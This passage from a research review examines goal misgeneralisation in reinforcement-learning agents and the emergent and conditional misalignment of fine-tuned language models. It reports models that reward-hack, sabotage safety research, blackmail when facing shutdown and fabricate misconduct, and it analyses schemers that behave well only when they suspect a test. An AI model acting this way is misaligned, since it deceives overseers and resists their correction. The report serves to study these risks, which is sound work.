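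*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for the gem in a smaller maze without dead ends. It also reports that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object does not by itself show skill.

### How rare the counterexamples can be

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further. On Armstrong and colleagues' figures, a program that only goes right misses about 44.5% of randomly placed coins, so with 2% of levels randomised it would miss the coin in only about 0.9% of all levels. A small difference in reward was therefore enough to change what the agents pursued.

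The counterexamples don't have to cover every case. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. In the maze, as Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, agents became more likely to find cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

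Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare distinguishing levels can be before an agent pursues the proxy instead of the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and an agent's score in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then scores at most α below the best possible agent on average. Training rarely finds the best possible agent, so suppose it can produce any agent whose average score is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, it can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. This proves only that goal misgeneralisation is possible, since training might still find an agent with the intended goal.

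The experiments trained a simulated mouse on three maze tasks and varied α, the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under standard training, which drew levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents in versions of the corner maze and of Keys and Chests pursued the proxy unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third task, where the cheese was usually on a dish in training but away from it in the test, 1% was enough. The threshold depends on the task, and perhaps on how much easier the proxy is to learn.

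### Choosing levels by regret

An agent's regret in a level is how far it falls short of the best possible score there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where θ is the level, V(π; θ) is the expected score of policy π, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Standard training maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the regret on whatever mixture makes it largest. If 1% of levels are distinguishing and an agent that follows the proxy scores 0 instead of 1 in each of them, its average loss is only 0.01. An adversary that chooses the levels can show it nothing but those, which raises the loss to 1.

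In the simplest version of the theory, the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could do as well as possible in every level, with zero regret. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after training.

Practical methods only approximate this. They store levels with high estimated regret and train on those more often. A more advanced method also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods led agents to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas standard training failed. The best combination, which edited levels and calculated the maximum score exactly, worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. But when the same editing method had to estimate the maximum from past attempts in Keys and Chests,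 it did worse than standard training, because high scores were unlikely to occur by chance in levels with few chests and the estimates were therefore poor.

These methods cannot find a kind of level that never appears, unless their edits can create it. They also need a correct reward in the levels that distinguish one goal from another, so they don't directly help with situations that are too dangerous to train on.

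Some agents ended up between the two aims, reaching the cheese in certain places but not others, much as one would expect from a conditional goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each set-up by moving the cheese around a single maze. Agents trained on more distinguishing levels or with a more advanced method reached the cheese in more positions.

### A network with two targets

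Langosco's team had trained a network with 3.5 million parameters on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network for the cause of this mixed behaviour.

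In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the split, or far from the split in a straight line.

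A planner with one fixed goal might also produce this pattern, if it valued both the cheese and the corner and preferred whichever was closer, but two details count against this explanation. The length of both trips should affect such a planner's choice, but the distance from the split to the corner had no predictive value on its own. The planner should also measure distance in steps, since walls can make a nearby square slow to reach. Yet the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese slightly improved the predictions, from 81.7% to 82.4%. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the aim of reaching it.

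The evidence from straight-line distance is fairly weak. Across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, its effect disappeared in three and reversed in one, while the effects of the other two distances kept the same direction in all 13. Two further networks were trained with cheese always in the top-right corner or within the top-right 2 × 2 squares, and their agents never pursued cheese outside the top-right area. A little variety in where the cheese was placed during training seems to have led agents to pursue cheese as well as the top-right corner.

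Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Replacing the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one channel, to a large positive value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Putting real cheese there worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

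The researchers could also weaken one of the agent's aims or strengthen the other. They made a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with and without cheese and taking the difference between its internal signals. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there, and the two edits worked together. However, adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking.

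This is good evidence that one network can hold partly separate mechanisms for two targets, with features of the maze affecting which one the agent pursues. It also fits Pope and Turner's shard theory (Turner supervised the project). But while the experiments located a target inside the network, they didn't find a process that compares routes to it. The results could come from a planner with a conditional goal or from a set of heuristics that respond to nearby cheese and otherwise move the agent up and to the right.

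### Goals or only heuristics?

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets three conditions for concluding that an agent plans: it must form plans, evaluate their consequences, and let them guide its actions. Researchers can test for these by looking for future actions in the agent's internal signals, checking whether it improves or abandons bad plans, and changing a plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Editing the cheese channels resembles the last test, except that it changes a target instead of a plan.

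Langosco and colleagues make no claim that their agents learned an internal search process. They do propose a behavioural test for goals. It compares two explanations of a path τ through a grid:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first number averages over possible goals R, and the second averages over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for responding to what is directly ahead. The weights η are set in advance. If the first number is larger, the path looks goal-directed. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location were given a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, while paths that were random until they hit a memorised route were given about 0.07.

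The test worked as intended on paths that Langosco and colleagues generated themselves. They did not apply it to the CoinRun agents, because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. The test also defines a device narrowly, so it would probably classify a table listing the best move from every square as goal-directed, even though the table does no planning.

Some behaviour looks more like heuristics. In Keys and Chests, the screen displays images of the keys the agent already holds. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those images instead of opening the remaining chests. An agent that had learned to approach anything that looks like a key might do this, but a planner that understood the game and whose goal was to collect more keys would have no reason to.

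*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another example, an agent whose policy is a decision tree that people can read directly. It was trained in a small grid where the goal and some lava never moved. The agent solved the task with rules that only kept an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. Training with the goal and lava in varying places produced a tree that solved the varied versions too. If the original agent had been an ordinary network, it would have been easy to mistake its wall-following for pursuit of the goal.

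### Measuring preferences and plans

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured what agents prefer across many new situations. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. Twelve had a single target, and the rest learned a second one afterwards. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the agent had never seen.

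To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the scores of three objects are 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88%. Although nothing in training required the agent's choices to be this consistent, scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

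Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the target's value reaches a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next target is a red ring, red already contributes 2, so red and ring gain only 1 each. This leaves red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. The agent should therefore prefer a black cross to a black ring 73% of the time, even though it was trained on rings more recently.

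The full model uses ten such values, while each network has 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, and it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than this example suggests. Their agents relied on shape more than colour, whereas the agents of Langosco and colleagues followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Which feature counts as simple may depend on details of the network or the images.

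The consistent scores are some evidence for general preferences, since an agent whose aims changed sharply from one pair to the next would not fit a single list. But all the tests used the same kind of maze, so they could not reveal aims that change between very different contexts. The scores could also come from heuristics that draw the agent towards certain colours and shapes. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once.

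In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time, and searched inside the network for plans. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

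Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal signals. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several steps long, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. This is better evidence of planning than success at the task alone. The attraction to the useless key looks more like a heuristic, so the model may well use both planning and heuristics.

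## Language models: traits that spread and traits tied to a cue

Researchers can test a language model in many more contexts than a maze-running agent, because it will answer questions on almost any subject. They can fine-tune it on one narrow task and then look for changes in its behaviour elsewhere. The results support both sides of the debate about general and conditional goals. Bad behaviour learned in one context can spread to unrelated ones, but it can also appear only when a prompt resembles the training data.

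### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They reported this in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026, and named it *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

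The training data required no change in behaviour outside coding. Both "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and a general readiness to harm people fit every example. The spread to other subjects must therefore come from the network's inductive bias or from what the model had learned before this training.

However, even in the original result, the misalignment was partly general and partly conditional on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned, compared with 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

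The effect also appears in models other than GPT-4o and with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between about 17% and 35% for several models and subjects.

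Some evidence suggests that training finds the broad solution more easily. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations (different directions in the model's internal signals) and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset to look for a different solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

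### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internals to find the cause. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice about the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

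They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on signals from GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's signals as it writes.

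Wang and colleagues found ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. They call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and in pretraining text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire.

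Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice about cars more probable, which lowers the training loss, but the same character gives bad advice about everything else. Some reasoning models mentioned such characters in their chains of thought, for instance a "bad boy persona".

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found a similar pattern in several other models. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity became less active. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment, so a switch of character is at most part of what fine-tuning does.

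The change is also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misaligned answers from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject seems to have suppressed the general misalignment while leaving more of the habit of writing insecure code.

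### Diluting the bad data

Developers rarely train a model on bad examples alone. A few bad examples are more likely to slip into a large, mostly harmless dataset. Dubiński and colleagues studied this case and found *conditional misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt shares features with the bad training data.

One of their datasets had 6,000 recipes. The fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 10%, 20% or 30% harmful recipes, then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a sea-themed version of each.

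With 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. At 100 answers per question, that puts its average rate below about 0.4%. On three of the sea-themed versions, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. It also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to several of the general questions even with 10% harmful recipes.

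In another experiment, they mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for answers in a code-like format. These are the average rates of misaligned answers:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, any mixture with up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding-style cue, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
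| Coding-style cue, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The proportion of benign data made little difference. Mixing in only 10% ordinary chat made the models look aligned on standard tests, and cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misalignment when the cue was present. Other reminders of coding also triggered misalignment, although a note that the user was a programmer had a weaker effect than a code template.

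On certain questions, misalignment under the cue peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, which the averages don't show. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this and concluded that it was not noise. The effect of mixing good and bad data is therefore more complicated than dilution.

### A general part and a conditional part

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples lowers the loss both by shifting the model's overall tendencies, which they call unconditional misalignment, and by teaching it tendencies that depend on features of the context. Benign data counteract the overall shift but do not necessarily remove the tendencies tied to a cue.

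A toy calculation illustrates the idea. Let the chance of a misaligned answer be

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bc)))

where c is 1 if the prompt resembles the bad data and 0 if it doesn't. The general tendency to misbehave is a, and b is what the cue adds. Suppose a starts at −6 and b at 0, so that p is about 0.25% everywhere. If all the training examples are bad code, c is always 1 and the loss depends only on a + b, so gradient descent raises both numbers equally. When their sum reaches 2, a is −2 and b is 4. The model then misbehaves 88% of the time with the cue and 12% of the time without it.

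Adding benign chat, where c is 0, penalises any rise in a and has no effect on b. If this holds a at −6, b must rise to 8 to fit the bad code. The model still misbehaves 88% of the time with the cue, but its rate without the cue stays at 0.25%.

In this calculation, the bad trait spreads when no examples contradict the general version of it, and becomes conditional when some do. That fits the smaller experiments, where a modest number of counterexamples could remove a general rule's advantage. Making behaviour depend on context also seems easy in practice, since a few thousand fine-tuning examples were enough to connect a cue to the trait.

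The order of training also matters. If the benign chat comes after the bad code, it can lower a from −2 to −6 while leaving b at 4, so the rate with the cue falls from 88% to 12%. Dubiński and colleagues tried this order with 10,000 examples of helpful chat. GPT-4o's rate under the coding cue fell to 0.41%, which is about ten times its rate without the cue but far below the 22% from mixed data. This later safety training removed most of the conditional misalignment too, at least in this small experiment.

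They stress that the triggered behaviour is broad. A model that sees the coding cue writes insecure code, but it also gives harmful advice, endorses extreme views and deceives people on subjects unrelated to coding. The network learned a trait that is general across topics but conditional on a feature of the prompt, so "general" and "conditional" are not exact opposites here.

### Uneven training data

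Most of these experiments used deliberately harmful data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar cue-triggered behaviour in models that companies had trained for ordinary use. After pretraining, developers train a model on many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each dataset also has incidental features, such as a typical phrasing, which the model can learn to treat as a cue for that behaviour.

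The clearest evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. In about 250 training examples, the user asked when a famous person had invented something that person did not invent, and the assistant corrected the mistake. The trained model also denied true claims phrased the same way, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained the model and found that either removing these examples or adding ones where the claim was true reduced the false denials.

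The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. Some habits like this survived later reinforcement learning.

Murray and colleagues also built a search tool that generates prompts and concentrates on the types that produce bad responses. It found misplaced behaviour in every model they tested, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. For example, 52% of the final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 led it to contradict the user without good reason, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the tool favours prompts that cause failures, these figures don't measure how often the failures occur in everyday use.

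They distinguish this from ordinary shortcut learning, where a correct feature usually exists. Here, the data show that a behaviour should sometimes occur but rarely specify exactly when, so the network has to infer when, and its inductive bias may lead it to rely on an arbitrary cue. Their examples look more like heuristics than goals, since a model that denies a true fact because of its phrasing isn't obviously pursuing a goal. They tested only single answers, not longer conversations.

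### Inoculation prompting

A training method called inoculation prompting deliberately makes a trait conditional. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they added a system prompt describing the model as always speaking Spanish. When tested without the prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt that described the assistant as malicious similarly reduced emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code, but became much less misaligned in general.

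Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure from training to change the model as a whole. For a trait that is either present or absent, the usual loss pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the trait. If p is 5% without the prompt and 95% with it, the prompt lowers 1 − p from 0.95 to 0.05, making the push 19 times weaker.

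Tan and colleagues found, however, that some system prompts could still bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues studied this further in GPT-4.1 models inoculated by training them to write insecure code under a prompt that called the assistant malicious. In testing, harmless instructions to be honest or truthful also led these models to give misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained with secure code.

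In a more extreme case, the training data mixed 90 harmless-looking facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers when a prompt used the formatting of those 90 examples. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most training runs. But when the inoculation prompt was present again, the rate approached 100%, and some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. Misaligned answers rose much less, from 6% to 13%. When training used a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

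Two changes to the training reduced the problem. The inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had trained on false answers it had written itself, and 21.6% of the time when another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training included the written reasoning behind each answer. A version with the reasoning removed reached 6.3%, so the reasoning itself probably accounts for only part of that drop.

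Which prompts will act as triggers is hard to guess from their wording, so Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared prompts by their effect on the network. They used inoculation prompting to train two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% with the training prompt. For many other prompts, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer and measured how close this was to its average state during training.

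This closeness predicted a prompt's strength as a trigger better than similarity of meaning did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 against 0.67 in the smaller model. The gap was wider in an experiment on capital letters, at 0.90 against −0.24. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is, and they acknowledge that correlation doesn't establish causation. But the result fits the earlier point that what matters is how close two contexts are in the network's representation, even when a person would see no resemblance.

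### From chat to agentic tasks

A context can also be a whole way of working, such as agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps with tools like a file editor or an email account. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose grading had exploitable flaws. The models learned reward hacking, which means earning reward through such flaws instead of doing the task. They also became broadly misaligned and even sabotaged safety research.

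MacDiarmid's team then gave the models standard safety training based on chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some agentic tests. A model that misbehaved in 40% of trials before the safety training, for example, could still misbehave in as many as 28% after it. The result resembles the coding assistant's situation, since a company that tested only its chat answers would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

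In the same project, inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, a better result than Dubiński and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Dubiński and colleagues point out that MacDiarmid's models trained on their own outputs and with written reasoning, the two changes that helped in the Dubiński study. The MacDiarmid tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they would not have revealed misalignment tied to it.

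Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, and those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never cheated. Jose and Stastny mention that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

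Anthropic has described a similar gap in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that was almost entirely chat and included no tool use. Adding tool descriptions to the training tasks substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tasks never needed the tools. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour was apparently tied to its own name.

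But good behaviour can also carry over from chat to agentic work. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant behaved well. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked at least as well, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

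So whether a trait spreads depends on what the training examples teach as well as on how similar the contexts are. Examples that show only the right action fit many narrow explanations for it. A stated reason rules out some of these and applies in more situations. This evidence comes from a company's measurements of its own models, mostly on tests where the right conduct is clear. Gaps in agentic work have persisted since then. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working autonomously.

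### Is a persona a goal?

Wang and colleagues interpret their toxic persona feature as a simulated character with consistent traits. Such traits differ from a planner's goal, because a person can be cruel or sarcastic in every conversation without trying to achieve any particular outcome.

In most tests for emergent misalignment, the model gives a single answer to a question such as what it would do if it ruled the world. These tests measure what the model says, which may have little to do with what it would work towards. The rates of misaligned answers also fit a trait better than a fixed goal. Betley's GPT-4o gave harmless answers to ordinary questions 80% of the time, and a planner intent on harm would have no obvious reason to do that unless it was trying to avoid notice.

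The trait doesn't seem to be a single trait either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. We would expect less variety if each model had acquired the same malicious goal.

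Agentic tests come closer to measuring goals because they can show a model taking steps towards an outcome. In one that Jose and Stastny used, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that its role will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It then has an opportunity to fabricate the offence. Learning to cheat on coding problems raised the average score across ten measures of misalignment, including this one.

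Even so, the goal could come from the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated their scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. If so, the character would stay the same across scenarios, but its goal would depend on the plot. In this report's terms, this would be a general trait with a conditional goal.

A persona may also be a set of heuristics about how a certain kind of character talks. The steering experiments show that a direction in the network affects behaviour across many subjects, but not whether a planner uses that direction to choose between outcomes.

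### What pretraining contributes

The sampling experiments on simplicity bias used networks with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights θ₀ that already contain a great deal of knowledge about people, fiction and code. For a function f, the relevant length is therefore closer to

K(f | θ₀)

the length of the shortest program for f when the program can call on the pretrained network at no cost. A malicious character would take a very long description from scratch. Given a network that has read thousands of novels, it may take only a few bits, much as Carlsmith's pointer to an existing concept does.

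So simplicity may still favour a broad trait, but pretraining determines which broad traits are simple. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models became somewhat misaligned even though nothing in the data was harmful, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. This is hard to explain with a measure of simplicity that ignores the content of human writing, because such a measure would not connect bad taste in music with malice.

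Other evidence is more direct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies directions for personas in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, and reports that intervening on them affects misalignment, with random directions as a control. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal signals before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, where the training signal is only a score. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

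Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how pretraining and new data might combine. Suppose pretraining makes a thoroughly malicious character 100 times as likely as a decent one who sabotages only code. If both would write the same insecure code, no amount of it changes that ratio. But in chat, the decent character would give a kind, helpful answer almost every time, and the malicious one only 1% of the time. One chat example with such an answer therefore makes the two about equally likely, and a second makes the decent character about 100 times as likely as the malicious one. Real models don't switch so cleanly, but the calculation suggests why a little benign chat had such a large effect in the mixing experiments.

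If pretraining supplies the associations, developers might change them in advance. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Jose and Stastny had less success with a similar method. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to find flaws in tests. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. In a control experiment, the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat also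 adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents like these can create a new association more reliably than they can override the old one between cheating and being bad.

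## What a general goal would let us predict about untested situations

Even if researchers established that a trained system pursues one goal in every context, it might not behave as well in new situations as it did in tests. That would depend on the goal and on what the system believes about its situation.

### Four assistants with the same test record

The coding assistant did well in chat, coding work and safety tests, and the company now leaves it running over a weekend with access to its own approval log. What we can infer from its record about its behaviour that weekend depends on how it works internally.

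Suppose the assistant has a general goal, and it is the intended one of doing what the user would want. Then the tests are good evidence of how it will behave over the weekend, because it will leave the log alone for the same reason it refused harmful requests. It may still make mistakes, such as deleting records that only look like duplicates, so its skills need testing in the new setting even if its goal doesn't.

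If the assistant's general goal is to win approval, it edits the log. Nothing it did in the tests suggested it would, because honest work was the best way to win approval there. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted the edit, and could also predict where else the assistant will misbehave.

If the assistant has conditional goals, its behaviour in a new context depends on which goal that context activates. The weekend run resembles ordinary coding work, so it probably activates the coding goal, and the assistant's behaviour is stable even though it has no general goal. In a context with mixed cues, such as a customer's complaint pasted into a code comment, past test results are a poor guide to what the assistant will do. Cases of conditional misalignment also show that tests can miss a harmful tendency if they don't include the cue that triggers it.

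A set of heuristics is reliable only when its triggers still fit the situation. If a familiar step for moving records fails, the assistant might overwrite a backup. But it is unlikely to edit the log, because training never connected that action with reward.

All four versions pass every test, so the results don't change their relative odds. If simplicity bias favours general goals, it can make both the approval-seeker and the well-meaning assistant more likely.

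A general goal would make an assistant behave consistently across contexts, but not necessarily well. In a hypothetical example, an assistant faces 100 untested contexts in which seeking approval and doing good work call for different actions. If it has a general goal that is equally likely to be approval or good work, it has a 50% chance of behaving well in all 100 contexts and a 50% chance of misbehaving in all 100, so the expected number of failures is 50. If it instead has conditional goals, with an independent 10% chance of a bad aim in each context, the expected number of failures is only 10, but the chance of no failures is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. One well-chosen test could settle all 100 cases if the goal is general, whereas conditional goals would require a separate check of each context.

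### A schemer's single aim

One well-chosen test is not enough if the assistant is a schemer. A schemer has the same aim everywhere, but it acts differently when it believes that nobody is watching. A planner chooses the action a with the highest expected value, given what it believes:

a* = argmax_a E[U | a, beliefs]

Here U measures how well the outcome serves the goal. U can stay fixed while the beliefs change, and the best action changes with the beliefs.

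Suppose a schemer thinks there is a probability q that it is in a test. Misbehaving gains it G if it is not, and costs it C if it is, because developers would retrain it. It misbehaves only if

(1 − q)G > qC, or equivalently q < G / (G + C)

If C is 99 times G, the model behaves well whenever it sees more than a 1% chance of a test. Developers who see it behave well at 5% therefore can't infer what it would do at 0.5%.

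Developers can set traps by staging fake opportunities to misbehave. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk, Evan Hubinger expects such traps to catch some early schemers, but he thinks that training a schemer on the results would mostly make it more careful. If retraining made it treat the loss from being caught as 999 times the gain from succeeding, it would misbehave only when it put the chance of being caught below 0.1%, down from 1%. Still, the schemer is in a difficult position, which Carlsmith compares to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into revealing themselves.

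The timing of a test also affects what its result shows. Carlsmith describes a system that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time, while training rewards only coins collected in the current episode (one stretch of training that earns its own reward). Developers could offer it fewer coins now for more later. Before the system understands that it is a model in training (situational awareness), it should accept the trade, and training can then correct it. Once it understands this, it may refuse in order to protect its goal. A refusal is therefore much better evidence of a harmless goal early in training than late.

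### Why simplicity might favour schemers

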